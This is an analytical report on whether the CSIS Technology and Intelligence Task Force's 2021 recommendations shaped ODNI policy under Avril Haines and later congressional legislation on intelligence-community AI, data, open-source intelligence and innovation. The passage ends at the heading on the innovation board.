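# The influence of the CSIS Technology and Intelligence Task Force on US intelligence-community AI policy

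## What did the task force recommend, and what was Avril Haines's part in it?

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, set up the Technology and Intelligence Task Force, a group of mostly former US officials who spent 2020 studying how American intelligence agencies should adopt artificial intelligence (AI) and related technology. The task force's final report, *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, appeared in January 2021 with 103 numbered recommendations. It addressed the most important ones to the incoming Director of National Intelligence, who was already publicly known to be Avril Haines. She had co-chaired the task force for roughly its first five months.

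The US intelligence community (IC) consists of 18 government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence. The best known are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Most of the others are part of the Defense Department or another department. A 2004 law, passed in response to the September 11 attacks, created the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) to coordinate them. When Joe Biden chose Haines as director (DNI), CNAS (2020), a think tank with Haines on its board, described the DNI as leader of the community and adviser to the president. "Leader" somewhat overstates the DNI's authority. The DNI and the principal deputy (PDDNI) can write common standards, shape the joint budget and appoint people to run shared projects, but the CIA and the NSA run their own operations. Haines could therefore have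 carried out some of the 103 recommendations on her own authority, while others needed action by agency heads or Congress.

### Members, method and money

CSIS (2020) announced the task force on 5 March 2020, with two co-chairs and twelve commissioners. The co-chairs were Avril Haines, who had been deputy director of the CIA and deputy national security adviser under Barack Obama, and Stephanie O'Sullivan, a former principal deputy director of national intelligence. Eleven of the commissioners had held senior posts in the agencies, the Pentagon, the armed forces, the Justice Department or Congress. They included former deputy heads of the CIA and the NSA and a former commander of US Central Command. The twelfth commissioner, Amy Zegart, was a Stanford scholar. Kathleen Hicks, who ran CSIS's international security programme, was senior adviser. Brian Katz, a CSIS fellow, was research director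 and wrote the three interim briefs.

The task force worked in three phases of three months each, which covered in turn how agencies collect intelligence, analyse it and deliver it to policymakers. In each phase the staff reviewed the literature, interviewed people in government and industry, and presented early findings at a formal meeting of the whole group. There were several dozen interviews and briefings over the year. The group limited itself to unclassified material and to technology that agencies could use soon, namely machine learning, cloud computing, sensors and data analytics, and it left out covert action.

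The task force relied on consultation rather than an experiment or an audit. Its final report does not estimate the cost of its recommendations, and some of its evidence is anecdotal. For example, to show that agencies buy software too slowly, it cites two unnamed firms. One took ten months to go from being awarded a contract to being on contract, and the other waited two and a half years between the statement of requirements and the first delivery.

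The report's acknowledgements thank ODNI for "critical guidance and insights throughout the year" and the professional staff of the House and Senate intelligence committees for their support. While it worked, the task force was therefore talking to the two institutions it hoped to persuade. If ODNI or Congress later did something the report had recommended, the idea may have started with them rather than with the task force.

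Four companies that sold to government paid for the project: Booz Allen Hamilton, Rebellion Defense, Redhorse and Thomson Reuters Special Services. Booz Allen is one of the big contractors to the intelligence agencies and supplies them with consultants, engineers and software. Rebellion Defense was a young company selling AI software for defence and national security. Redhorse sells data and technology services to federal agencies, and Thomson Reuters Special Services sells them data and research. Booz Allen's *Maintaining the Intelligence Edge*, a page on the company's website, promotes the report as practical advice and mentions the sponsorship.

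Several recommendations would plainly benefit companies of this kind. R9 urges agencies to quickly buy commercial AI products that sort and summarise text, and R62 proposes sharing data and algorithms with selected firms. More than a dozen technology companies, including Palantir, Microsoft, Google and Primer AI, also briefed the task force. The final report's passages on machine summaries cite the company blog of Primer, which sells such software. None of this shows that a sponsor or vendor wrote a recommendation, and former officials had their own reasons to want better tools. But CSIS's stated safeguards are thin. The notice at the end of the first brief, CSIS's *The Intelligence Edge*, names the sponsors, calls CSIS research nonpartisan and nonproprietary, and adds that CSIS takes no policy positions and that the views are the author's. Neither the brief nor the final report describes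 any rule that kept sponsors away from the drafts.

### Findings and recommendations

The final report has three main findings. The first is that existing tools could already schedule satellites and other sensors, sift an analyst's incoming reports and translate intercepted speech, so agencies did not need to wait for future technology. The second is that culture was the main obstacle. Officers trusted secret sources over public ones, managers who moved on after two or three years had little reason to back a slow project, and the system punished failure more than it rewarded useful risks. The third is a warning that agencies that failed to adapt would lose ground to China and Russia and become irrelevant at home, because private firms with commercial satellite images and public data could inform policymakers sooner and more cheaply.

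The recommendations reflect the emphasis on culture. Only 27 of the 103 deal with intelligence work itself (collection, analysis, delivery and open sources). The other 76 deal with what the task force called enablers, such as hiring, procurement, partnerships and data systems. Partnerships with companies, universities and allies account for 21 of them, and ethics and governance for four. The table lists the recommendations that matter most for later policy.

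| Number | Proposal | Who was to act |
|---|---|---|
| R4 | Double the posts for collecting intelligence on foreign science and technology by 2023 | Collection agencies, with Congress |
| R25 | Commission a study of how to organise open-source intelligence | ODNI, with Congress |
| R26 | Name a lead for open-source intelligence across the IC | ODNI |
| R44 | Launch an Intelligence Innovation Initiative | The next DNI |
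| R45 | Put the PDDNI in charge of innovation, as that official's top priority | The DNI |
| R58 | Set up an Intelligence Innovation Board with outside technologists, researchers and investors | The IC, with the board inside ODNI |
| R80 | Create a flexible, multiyear technology investment fund | The IC, with Congress |
| R90 | Agree common standards for preparing, tagging and labelling data | The IC's chief data and information officers |
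| R92 | Assemble large classified training data sets that any agency can use | The IC chief data officer |
| R97 | Establish a national centre that attacks AI systems in simulation to find their weaknesses | ODNI, with the Defense Department |
| R98 | Adopt best practice in testing and validating AI | ODNI and the agencies |
| R101 | Set common standards for explaining AI's part in an intelligence product | The agencies |
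| R102 | Borrow transparency methods from companies and researchers | The agencies |
| R103 | Form a working group on documenting and reducing bias in AI | ODNI |

The task force thought that staff would not risk using new tools without backing from senior leaders, so it recommended a named senior official, a board where agencies could hear from people outside government, and a fund whose money would not expire with the yearly budget. The board would meet quarterly and have standing committees for particular technologies. The fund would concentrate on fields such as biotechnology and quantum computing, and on versions of AI built for sensitive intelligence work.

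The task force had the most trouble with open-source intelligence (OSINT), which agencies produce from publicly or commercially available information. The IC's open-source centre sat in one directorate of the CIA. According to the report, no commissioner thought that was the right place for it, but they could not agree on a better one. A new agency would give OSINT an advocate, but the government would have to build it almost from nothing. The State Department was used to working with unclassified material but was too removed from daily intelligence work. ODNI could serve every agency, but its job was to coordinate, not to run a large production centre. So the task force settled for recommending a study (R25) and an interim lead (R26). The report firmly says that OSINT should rank beside human sources and intercepts as a core discipline. The task force also expected a legal problem because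 public data sets contain a lot of information about Americans, so R100 asks ODNI's civil liberties office to work out how agencies could use such data while respecting individual rights.

The data recommendations rest on the fact that a machine-learning system learns badly from examples if agencies label the same object differently. A company can pay strangers on the internet to label a million pictures, but an intelligence agency needs cleared staff to label secret ones by hand. Common labels (R90) would let the agencies pool their labeled data, and the pooled sets in R92 would have to follow those labels.

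The concern behind testing was that an adversary might slip false data into a training set, or that a system that worked in the laboratory might drift or fail in unfamiliar conditions. Explainability matters because analysts have to show how they reached a judgement, and they can't do that if the judgement rests on a model whose workings nobody can follow. R102 suggests "model cards", short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs.

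### Haines's involvement, by date

Two of the three briefs appeared while Haines was co-chair. The first, a framing paper dated 17 April 2020, already raises most of the themes above: the value of open sources, siloed data, inconsistent labels, slow procurement, and algorithms that analysts cannot explain. The second, CSIS's *The Collection Edge*, came out on 13 July. It reports on the first research phase and covers procurement in more detail, calling for policymakers and Congress to be more tolerant of occasional failure. Neither brief contains numbered recommendations.

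FOX 2 Detroit's *Who is Avril Haines, Joe Biden's director of national intelligence nominee?* reports, based on a statement from Biden, that Haines had led his transition's national security and foreign policy team since June 2020, when he was still campaigning for president. That role overlapped with her last weeks at the task force. CSIS records that she stepped down as co-chair and left the group at the end of July, but gives no reason.

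The third brief, CSIS's *The Analytic Edge*, followed on 9 October without her. Biden named her as his choice for DNI on 23 November, as WITF's *Biden makes historic picks in naming foreign policy, national security teams* (2020) reported. CSIS presented the final report at an online event on 14 January 2021 and listed ten commissioners as speakers. Haines was not among them, but neither was O'Sullivan, so her absence proves little by itself. The Senate confirmed her as DNI on 20 January.

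Some accounts nevertheless credit her as chair of the final report. The Intelligence Studies Project's *ISP Participates in Task Force on Technology and Intelligence* (2021) is a news item from a University of Texas centre whose director was one of the commissioners. It describes the task force as chaired by O'Sullivan and "DNI-designate Avril Haines" and does not mention that Haines had left more than five months earlier. The mistake is easy to make because the report lists her first among the co-chairs and notes her departure in a footnote.

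A fair amount of the final report's diagnosis dates from Haines's time on the task force. Much of it is in the April brief, and the final report's notes trace two later points to July 2020: a senior intelligence official's remarks about the shortage of usable training data, which bear on R90, and a discussion of privacy and open sources, which bears on R100. The final report's remedies depart from the April brief, which expressed doubt that "entire new entities" would solve the problem. The final report proposes an innovation board and a testing centre, and treats a new agency for OSINT as a serious option. The task force acknowledges the change on OSINT, saying it had set out to avoid a reorganisation but had come to think one necessary. Haines may have heard early versions of these ideas, or argued for them, but CSIS first published them as a set of recommendations almost half a year after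 she left.

On AI testing, Haines influenced the task force, rather than the other way around. On 5 October 2020 the consulting firm WestExec Advisors released a paper she had written with Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, and Gabrielle Chefitz. According to CSET's *Building Trust Through Testing*, the paper argued that sound testing makes people trust AI systems and so speeds up their use. (CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, and its founding director, Jason Matheny, was a commissioner of the task force.) The paper dealt with the Defense Department, whose testing system was built for hardware and conventional software, not for models that learn from data. CSET's *Defense Department Must Modernize to Support Artificial Intelligence Development* lists the difficulties the paper identified, including brittle models, scarce data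 and the complexity of fitting AI into larger systems. The paper called for more research with industry and universities, a coordinating body in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and a framework for matching the amount of testing to the risk. According to CSET's *Former national security leaders want DOD to work more collaboratively*, it also called for a cross-functional team reporting to the office of the Deputy Secretary of Defense.

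At the paper's launch, Flournoy said that the intelligence agencies should also invest in red-teaming, or attacking one's own systems to find their flaws. Haines asked whether high standards could promote innovation "as opposed to stifling it". Three months later, the final report cited the paper in support of both R97 and R98. If ODNI under Haines then took up AI testing, the task force is unlikely to have given her the idea, since it had already cited her work on the subject.

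### Other members who entered government

Three more people from the task force took posts in the Biden administration in 2021. Hicks left the group in January and became Deputy Secretary of Defense in February, which put her in charge of the office that Haines and her co-authors had wanted their testing team to report to. Matheny, who had earlier run the IC's advanced research agency, joined the White House in March and worked on technology and national security for the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. John Carlin returned to the Justice Department in January as acting Deputy Attorney General, and stayed on as principal associate deputy after the Senate confirmed a permanent Deputy Attorney General.

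Katz also left the task force in January 2021, but CSIS's page for the final report lists him as a non-resident adjunct fellow, with no mention of a government post.

The task force's ideas could have reached government through these three people, but their careers are weak evidence that this happened. Hicks and Matheny dealt with defence and technology policy every day and had many other sources of ideas. Carlin's job had little to do with how intelligence agencies buy software, and none of the three worked at ODNI.

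### Telling influence from resemblance

Haines ran ODNI for four years after the task force published its report, and with 103 recommendations, some were bound to resemble later government actions. This section calls such a resemblance a match, and treats it as documented influence only when a law, a strategy, an official or a committee report cites the task force as a source.

1. **Did the policy come after the report?** Some recommendations ask agencies to carry on with what they were doing. R40 wants the CIA to keep building up its existing research arm, CIA Labs, and R32 wants virtual internships to continue. Nobody can credit the task force with those.
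2. **Is the resemblance specific?** A quarterly board of outside technologists and investors, inside ODNI and with that name, would be hard to arrive at by accident. "Adopt best practices" in testing (R98) would match almost any sensible policy.
3. **Does any document name the task force?** This is the best evidence available, though silence does not settle the matter, because officials often borrow ideas without a citation.
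4. **Did another body propose it first?** If so, the task force may have added a voice to an idea without being its source.

The last of these rules out many claims. The final report describes itself as building on the AIM initiative ("Augmenting Intelligence Using Machines"), the AI strategy that ODNI published in January 2019 under an earlier director. R28, on a new strategy for hiring and keeping talent, explicitly starts from AIM, and the passages on inconsistent labels and data silos also cite it. So ODNI had its own AI plan, which identified some of the same data problems, two years before the task force reported.

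The AI ethics framework that ODNI issued for the IC in June 2020 is an equally clear forerunner of the recommendations on explainability and bias. The final report cites it next to R101 and again when discussing bias, the subject of R103. The task force also cites the House Intelligence Committee's 2020 study of innovation in the agencies, *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile*, when it thanks the committees' staff.

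The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created in 2018, also sent recommendations to Congress and the president from 2019 to 2021. R52 proposes a committee on emerging technology led jointly by the PDDNI, the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and it states that NSCAI had already recommended this. R34 concerns graduates of a digital service academy that NSCAI had proposed in July 2020. Matheny served on both NSCAI and the task force. Because NSCAI, unlike a think tank, had a mandate to advise Congress, it is the likelier source of a law that follows recommendations from both bodies, unless documents show otherwise.

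A few of the recommendations cannot be checked from public information. R4 was to double, by 2023, the number of people assigned to collect intelligence on foreign technology, but the IC does not publish that number. Outsiders also cannot check R5, which was to rank science and technology higher in the classified list of intelligence priorities, or R36, which concerned new methods for handling human sources where cameras and digital traces are widespread.

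## What did ODNI do about AI, data and open sources under Haines?

Avril Haines testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee on 19 January 2021, five days after CSIS launched its final report. Technology took up little of the session. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript, *Open Hearing* (2021), she wanted to "turn the ongoing technological revolution from a threat to an advantage", but she named no programme for doing it. When Senator Dianne Feinstein asked for her top three priorities, she chose strengthening the institution and trust in it, matching resources to threats such as China, and building partnerships, including with universities and companies. She also suggested to other senators that technology might help agencies reuse each other's work and reduce the over-classification of documents.

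Haines did not mention the task force in the open session, and nobody raised open-source intelligence as a discipline. This proves little, because the hearing took place two weeks after the attack on the Capitol and the senators mostly wanted to hear about China, domestic extremism, Iran and the SolarWinds hack, a breach of government networks through commercial software.

The committee was more curious about her work for WestExec, the firm that released her paper on testing AI. In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2021), Haines named the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, as the client that sponsored the paper. The paper was the only AI policy work she described to the senators, and it came from outside the task force.

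### Innovation and its leadership

CSIS had urged the new DNI to commit early to an Intelligence Innovation Initiative (R44) and to make innovation the top priority of the principal deputy, the PDDNI (R45). Stacey Dixon, the nominee for that job, was deputy director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, and had previously led the IC's advanced research agency. In her written answers to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, published in *Additional Pre-Hearing Questions for Dr. Stacey Dixon* (2021), she said Haines planned to have her integrate the IC's "budget and resources, policies, capabilities, collection, and technology".

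This is a weak match for R45. Technology is one item among several, and Dixon explained the choice by her own background. She also listed the qualities Haines had said she wanted in a deputy, which included commitment to the workforce, tighter coordination and good stewardship of money, but not innovation. Dixon thought hiring, developing and keeping skilled people was the IC's hardest management problem. She also expected no extra money in the short term, which made it a poor time for the multiyear technology fund in R80.

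The closest thing to R44 came much later, in August 2024. In *DNI Haines' As-Delivered Remarks at 2024 INSA/AFCEA Intelligence and National Security Summit*, Haines (2024) described an effort by all the agencies' leaders to "truly revolutionize" their work with companies and researchers. She was speaking to two professional associations that bring together intelligence officials and contractors. She argued that the most advanced work in many fields now happened outside government, and that ties between officials and firms too often ended when the people who built them changed jobs.

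ODNI had already set up an Office of Partnership Engagement to support the effort and judge its results. It had also issued guidance and begun training on "other transaction authority", which allows flexible agreements that avoid many ordinary procurement rules and which Congress had recently expanded for the IC. Agency leaders had agreed to add engagement with outsiders to staff performance reviews. Pilot courses on emerging technology for procurement staff were due to start that autumn, and ODNI wanted more contracts that any agency could use.

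Several of these resemble the task force's recommendations. It had called for contracting officials to learn rapid procurement methods (R51) and for contract vehicles open to the whole IC (R50). The performance reviews fit its complaint that the system gave officers little reason to take risks. But Haines said where many of the ideas came from, and she cited existing government programmes and no think tank. The plan to train staff in preparing secret material for release built on a Defense Intelligence Agency model, and a new team for sharing threat information with companies copied one at the National Counterterrorism Center. She also conceded that the IC "has often tried, and failed, to do this effectively", and recalled officials talking about better partnerships when she joined the government two decades earlier, so that idea need not have come from a think tank.

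The innovation board (R58) is the better test because it is so specific. CSIS also gave the board a part in at least six other recommendations, from sharing algorithms with firms to placing officers in technology companies. Haines did not mention such a board in a speech on this subject. The nearest item was a planned external research council, which would give the National Intelligence Council (the IC's centre for long-range analysis) access to outside research. That council was meant to improve analysts' judgements, not to advise agencies on what to buy or build. ODNI does not appear to have created either the initiative or the board under the names CSIS proposed.

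### A chief AI officer without command of the agencies

By spring 2024 Haines had named John Beieler, who led science and technology at ODNI, as the IC's chief AI officer. He advised her on AI and led a council of chief AI officers from the individual agencies. This post is not among the 103 recommendations. The closest is R79, which would have raised ODNI's head of science and technology to chief technology officer for the whole IC. That role would also have put a technical official near the DNI, but it covered technology in general.

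Beieler could bring the agencies together, draft common policy and press them to follow it, but neither he nor ODNI as a whole could order the CIA to adopt a model or the NSA to switch one off. Haines had accepted this limit at her hearing, where she agreed that ODNI should coordinate the agencies' work rather than repeat it.

In January 2025, at the end of Haines's tenure, ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 505, a policy on AI for all the agencies. The directive gave the chief AI officer and the council a firmer basis than a personal appointment by the DNI. ODNI does not appear to have published an AI strategy to replace AIM, the 2019 plan.

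The directive followed a national security memorandum on AI that Biden signed in October 2024. An accompanying governance framework, which covered the intelligence agencies, prohibited some uses of AI and required agencies to test high-impact systems, assess their risks (including bias) and keep inventories of them. These rules overlap with the task force's concerns about testing (R98) and bias (R103), but the White House wrote the rules for the whole national security establishment, and ODNI had to carry them out regardless of what CSIS had recommended.

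There is less evidence on explainability standards (R101) and model cards (R102). ODNI announced no working group on bias (R103) under Haines, though one could have met without publicity. Any later rules on explainability or bias also had an older source within ODNI, its June 2020 ethics framework.

The NSA opened an AI Security Center, whose purpose Haines described as working with industry to secure AI. The national testing centre in R97 addressed related security dangers, but the NSA's centre had a different owner and a broader job, and Haines said it was modelled on the NSA's own Cybersecurity Collaboration Center.

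### The data strategy

In July 2023 ODNI published the IC Data Strategy 2023–2025. The problem it addressed was that the agencies were not putting data and AI tools to use fast enough or widely enough. It had four focus areas:

- **Managing data from end to end.** Agencies were to plan for a data set's whole life, from the moment they collected or bought it until they disposed of it.
- **Making data interoperable.** People and machines in one agency should be able to find and use data held by another, and to analyse it quickly.
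- **Widening partnerships.** The IC was to work with companies, universities and allies on data and digital tools.
- **Training the workforce.** Staff in every kind of job, not only data scientists, needed to be able to work with data.

The IC chief data officer, Lori Wade, coordinated the strategy, and the 18 agencies were to carry it out through their own chief data officers. Her post predated the final report, in which CSIS addressed R90 to the "recently established" chief data officer, so the task force was recommending work that was already part of her job.

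The second focus area depends on common standards of the kind recommended in R90. However, the strategy tells agencies to make their data compatible without setting standard labels, so it shares only R90's general aim. The focus area also had origins in AIM and in the IC's data strategy for 2017 to 2021.

R92 went further and proposed large classified training sets that any agency could use. The 2023 strategy had a similar aim, but agencies would keep their own data and make it easier for others to find and for AI systems to use. This avoids the hard question of who would own and guard a shared collection. An analyst might notice little difference, but for someone training a model, permission to search 18 holdings is much less useful than one large set with consistent labels. The strategy does not appear to cite the task force.

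### The open-source strategy and the CIA's role

ODNI and the CIA issued the IC OSINT Strategy 2024–2026 in March 2024. They called OSINT "the INT of first resort" in the title, meaning the kind of intelligence to try before spies or intercepts. CSIS had also wanted OSINT to become a core "INT", but officials had been calling open sources the "source of first resort" since the mid-2000s.

The first of the strategy's four goals was to coordinate purchases of open-source data and share the results, so agencies would not pay for the same data twice. The second was to manage collection jointly, so each agency could see what the others were gathering and where the gaps were. The third concerned new tools, including AI, and the fourth concerned common training and professional standards for OSINT officers.

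ODNI and the CIA divided the leadership of open-source intelligence (OSINT). The CIA director remained the functional manager for OSINT, responsible for developing the discipline across the IC. The CIA also kept the Open Source Enterprise, the main production centre. ODNI's OSINT executive, Jason Barrett, worked on policy and coordination among the agencies.

Barrett's post fairly closely matches R26, in which CSIS asked ODNI to name a lead who would bring OSINT into the agencies' daily methods and products. Barrett was not the only lead, though, because the CIA director held the senior role. The idea was also not new, since ODNI had appointed an assistant deputy director for open source in 2005, the year the office opened. The task force may have helped to revive the post, but no public document credits the task force with this, and the 2024 strategy does not appear to mention it.

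ODNI did less about R25. It does not appear to have published a study of how to organise OSINT, and the strategy built on the existing structure. The open-source centre stayed at the CIA, despite the commissioners' objections. ODNI thus took up the milder of the two proposals without changing the arrangement that had prompted them.

### Buying data about Americans

The policy on commercially available information has the clearest origin of anything ODNI did in this area. It traces back to Senator Ron Wyden, who complained at the January 2021 hearing that agencies were getting around legal protections by buying Americans' private data. He asked Haines to tell the public when they did this and on what legal basis. She replied that she was not up to date on the purchases but, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, would try to publish "a framework that helps people understand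 the circumstances under which we do that".

A panel of outside advisers reported to her on the subject in January 2022, and ODNI released a declassified version of the report in June 2023. The panel thought that purchased data had intelligence value. It also warned that such data could reveal intimate details about people, for example through the movements of their phones, and that names removed from a data set were often easy to restore. The IC did not know everything its agencies were buying. The panel advised it to catalogue the purchases, set common rules for them and give agencies more precise guidance on the most sensitive data.

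ODNI published its framework for commercially available information in May 2024. General principles covered all such information, and stricter ones covered "sensitive" data, which broadly meant data sets with a lot of personal information about Americans or with especially private details. Before acquiring sensitive data, an agency had to consider why it needed the data, where the seller got it and how it might harm privacy. The agency then had to apply suitable protections, such as limits on who could search the data, and record its decisions. ODNI also promised to report to the public every two years.

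Haines largely kept her promise on openness with the framework, but it did not resolve Wyden's underlying complaint. Agencies could still buy data they would have needed a court order to demand from a phone company. The framework regulated these purchases without requiring a warrant or ruling out any broad category of data.

R100 had proposed an "Open Source and Civil Liberties Initiative" to deal with the same tension. ODNI addressed only purchased data rather than open sources as a whole, but its work was more concrete and set duties that agencies had to meet. Wyden and Senator Martin Heinrich were already pursuing the issue when CSIS published, and Haines later kept a public promise she had made in answer to Wyden. The task force played at most a supporting role.

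### Recommendations and actions compared

| Recommendation | ODNI action under Haines | Date | How specific is the match? | Earlier source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R25: study of how to organise OSINT | No published study; strategy kept the CIA's central role | March 2024 | None | Not applicable |
| R26: OSINT lead | OSINT executive at ODNI, alongside the CIA director as functional manager | In post by March 2024 | Fairly close | ODNI's open-source post of 2005 |
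| R44: innovation initiative | Joint effort on partnerships and procurement, under no such name | August 2024 | Loose | AIM (2019) and agencies' own programmes |
| R45: innovation as the PDDNI's top priority | Technology included in Dixon's portfolio | 2021 | Weak | None known |
| R58: innovation board | No board announced; research council planned for analysts | August 2024 | None | Not applicable |
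| R90: common data standards | IC Data Strategy, with interoperability as a goal | July 2023 | Same direction, less exact | AIM and the 2017–2021 data strategy |
| R100: open sources and civil liberties | Advisory report and framework on purchased data | January 2022 and May 2024 | Same concern, different form | Pressure from Wyden and Heinrich |
| R103: working group on AI bias | No group announced; AI directive issued | January 2025 | Weak | IC ethics framework (2020) |

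## Did Congress write the recommendations into law?

Avril Haines could set policy for the agencies, but only Congress could create a permanent new office or a fund whose money outlasts the budget year. Congress has since enacted two of the task force's bigger ideas in some form: an innovation board (R58) and a small technology unit that resembles the procurement hub in R54. The board had appeared in a House committee's study before CSIS proposed it. The hub is stronger evidence of the task force's influence, though no law or committee report appears to credit the task force.

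Most of this legislation comes through the intelligence authorization act. Each year the House and Senate intelligence committees write their own bills and publish reports on them. Negotiators then merge the two versions and usually attach the result to the much larger defense authorization act in December. They drop many sections in the process, so a section in a committee's bill shows only what that committee wanted. An authorization act permits spending, but the money has to come from a separate appropriations act.

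### What Congress had before the final report

On 6 October 2020, three months before CSIS published its recommendations, a subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee released *Rightly Scaled, Carefully Open, Infinitely Agile* after 18 months' work. Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee. The report recommended an "Intelligence Innovation Board", the name CSIS later used in R58. The subcommittee modelled the board on the Defense Innovation Board, through which executives and academics advise the Pentagon.

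The subcommittee's other overlapping proposals included talent exchanges and a science and engineering fellowship. It also urged Congress to make more use of multiyear funds. It admitted that members sometimes deride these as "slush funds", so it suggested strict rules for notifying Congress and getting its approval. It noted that the committee's fiscal 2021 bill commissioned an independent study of how to govern open-source intelligence, so the request to ODNI and Congress in R25 was already in a House bill.

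The two groups knew each other's work. The subcommittee's staff consulted Jason Matheny, a member of the task force, and the task force had help from the staff of both intelligence committees. CSIS also hosted Himes for a webinar on the study nine days after its release. Ideas could easily have passed in both directions. The publication dates don't show who thought of something first, but they do rule out the final report as the source of anything in the House study.

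The proposed steering committee on emerging technology (R52) goes back even further, to an NSCAI recommendation of March 2020, as CSIS acknowledged. Congress acted on part of the idea in section 236 of the fiscal 2021 defense authorization act, which allowed the Secretary of Defense to set up a steering committee on emerging technology and national security threats. Its listed members were all Pentagon officials, so the law did not create the joint leadership with the PDDNI that NSCAI and CSIS wanted. The act became law on 1 January 2021, two weeks before the launch of CSIS's final report, so the report cannot have caused the provision.

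### Fiscal 2022 and 2023

The fiscal 2022 act, which became law in March 2022, was the first to follow the final report. It does not appear to contain the innovation initiative, the board or the technology fund. One section listed 24 terms for the IC to define but did not include "artificial intelligence". The House Intelligence Committee proposed adding it in the next year's bill, published with the committee's report as *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2023* (2022).

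Congress did much more in the fiscal 2023 act, signed in December 2022, which has a title on AI and emerging technology. The main provision is section 6702, reproduced in *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6702*, an entry in ETO AGORA, a Georgetown University database of AI laws. The DNI must set and regularly review policies to speed up AI adoption, and must advise the agencies on budgeting for it. Each agency head must name a senior official to oversee AI, and these officials meet regularly with the DNI.

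None of the 103 recommendations was for an AI lead in every agency. The closest, R45, was to put one official in charge of innovation for the whole IC. Section 6702 also names a source, which is unusual, by requiring the new policies to be consistent with the AI ethics principles and framework that ODNI had issued in 2020. This documents ODNI's influence on Congress rather than the task force's.

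Section 6721 set up checks on whether the agencies were making progress. According to ETO AGORA's *FY2023 NDAA, Section 6721* (2022), each AI lead had 180 days to report on the agency's efforts. Inspectors general had two years to audit those efforts, with input from the people in charge of contracting, personnel, budgets and operations. The task force had complained about obstacles in those same areas, but so had the House study. The DNI also had to report on progress within a year and then annually for three more years. Those reports may be classified, so the public may never learn from them whether adoption sped up.

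Section 6713 started a pilot for projects that have a working prototype but that no agency has a budget to buy in quantity. The House committee's version would have required each of five agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, to pick at least five such projects a year and list them separately in its long-term budget plans. The enacted law calls them "Emerging Technology Transition Projects". CSIS had described the same gap, known in procurement as the "valley of death", but its nearest recommendation (R56) was that agencies release early versions of software and improve them with users' feedback.

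The House committee's bill was closer to the task force's recommendations on data than the final act was. It included a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force, that the DNI should acquire common infrastructure such as training data and IC-wide contracts for people to label it, which is similar to the shared training sets in R92. Section 6702 of the act refers only to "associated data" and other things that AI systems need. The same title of the act did put the IC chief data officer, whom CSIS wanted to carry out R90 and R92, into statute.

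The House bill also set a target for the procurement training in R51. By October 2024, at least half of the contracting staff who bought technology were to be trained to sign flexible agreements outside the normal procurement rules. Here too, the House study had noted that lawyers and procurement officials avoided these agreements because they did not know them well.

### From "ICWERX" to the IC Innovation Unit

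R54 is the recommendation most likely to have affected a law. In it, CSIS suggested that ODNI examine options for ICWERX, an intelligence version of AFWERX and SOFWERX. Those two programs connect the Air Force and the military's special operations forces, respectively, with small technology firms.

In 2022 the House committee's bill required the DNI to report within 180 days on whether the IC would benefit from a new organisation called ICWERX. The DNI was to count the small and medium-sized technology companies that had supplied the IC in each of the previous five years, identify what agencies needed but lacked to work with such firms, and weigh the costs and benefits of the new body. DefenseScoop, a trade news site, covered the proposal as a provision of the defense bill, and the provision appears to have become section 6722 of the final act.

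That report would have been due in June 2023. In August, the House Intelligence Committee published its next bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), which included an "Intelligence Community Innovation Unit" but not ICWERX. Congress enacted the unit that December. The table compares R54 with the current text of the law, *50 U.S.C. § 3034c*.

| | R54 (January 2021) | IC Innovation Unit (December 2023) |
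|---|---|---|
| First step | ODNI examines options | DNI sends Congress a plan within 180 days |
| Place | ODNI, under a chief technology officer | ODNI, under a director who reports to the DNI |
| Work | Innovation and procurement | Finding commercial technology, advising agencies, moving prototypes into production, dealing with smaller firms |
| Staff | "Sufficient resources and personnel" | At most 50 full-time posts, besides the director |
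| Money | Not specified | DNI creates the unit only if an appropriations act provides funds for it |
| Powers | Not specified | Only those the DNI already has |
| Alternative | Intelligence cells inside AFWERX and SOFWERX | None |
| Lifetime | Not specified | Five years from its creation |

The timing fits, since Congress acted almost three years after CSIS published.

The resemblance is weaker for the unit than for the study that came before it. Both R54 and the unit would put a team inside ODNI to bring in outside technology, but many people wanted that. CSIS imagined a procurement hub, whereas Congress created something closer to an adviser and go-between, which cannot restrict what agencies do and which they don't have to use. In *2024 NDAA Requires Intelligence Community to Establish Innovation Unit*, Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for government contractors, compared the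 new unit to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which helps the military buy commercial technology. The House committee had already listed the Defense Innovation Unit, alongside AFWERX, as a model for ICWERX. The article's headline overstates the law, because the DNI had to write a plan but did not have to open the unit unless Congress paid for it.

No committee report on these acts appears to credit the task force with a provision. The statute creating the unit mentions neither the task force nor NSCAI, and the House committee's 2022 text on ICWERX refers instead to AFWERX and the Defense Innovation Unit. The House study of October 2020 cites NSCAI and CSIS but does not name the task force. The CSIS recommendations it summarises concern "must win" technologies and cooperation with allies on standards, and seem to come from other work at the think tank.

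The last test is whether another body had the idea first. The House study praised Kessel Run, an Air Force software team that updates its products several times a day, and called for the IC to make more use of In-Q-Tel, the non-profit investor that the IC funds. Neither is the same as a new hub at ODNI, and no earlier public proposal is an obvious source for the name ICWERX.

R54 therefore probably prompted the 2022 study, directly or through conversations with committee staff. R54 and the House bill use the same name and the same cautious first step, and the bill came only about 18 months after the report. But the name is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who knew AFWERX and SOFWERX and wanted one for the IC might well have called it ICWERX. The task force deserves at most partial, indirect credit for the unit itself, since Congress dropped the name and leaned towards a different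 Pentagon model.

ODNI does not appear to have opened the unit, but the name ICWERX is used elsewhere. DefenseScoop filed a story under that name about the CIA and US Special Operations Command preparing to assess new technology for use in the field. If that is the hub CSIS had in mind, it developed around an agency with its own operations rather than inside ODNI.

### The innovation board

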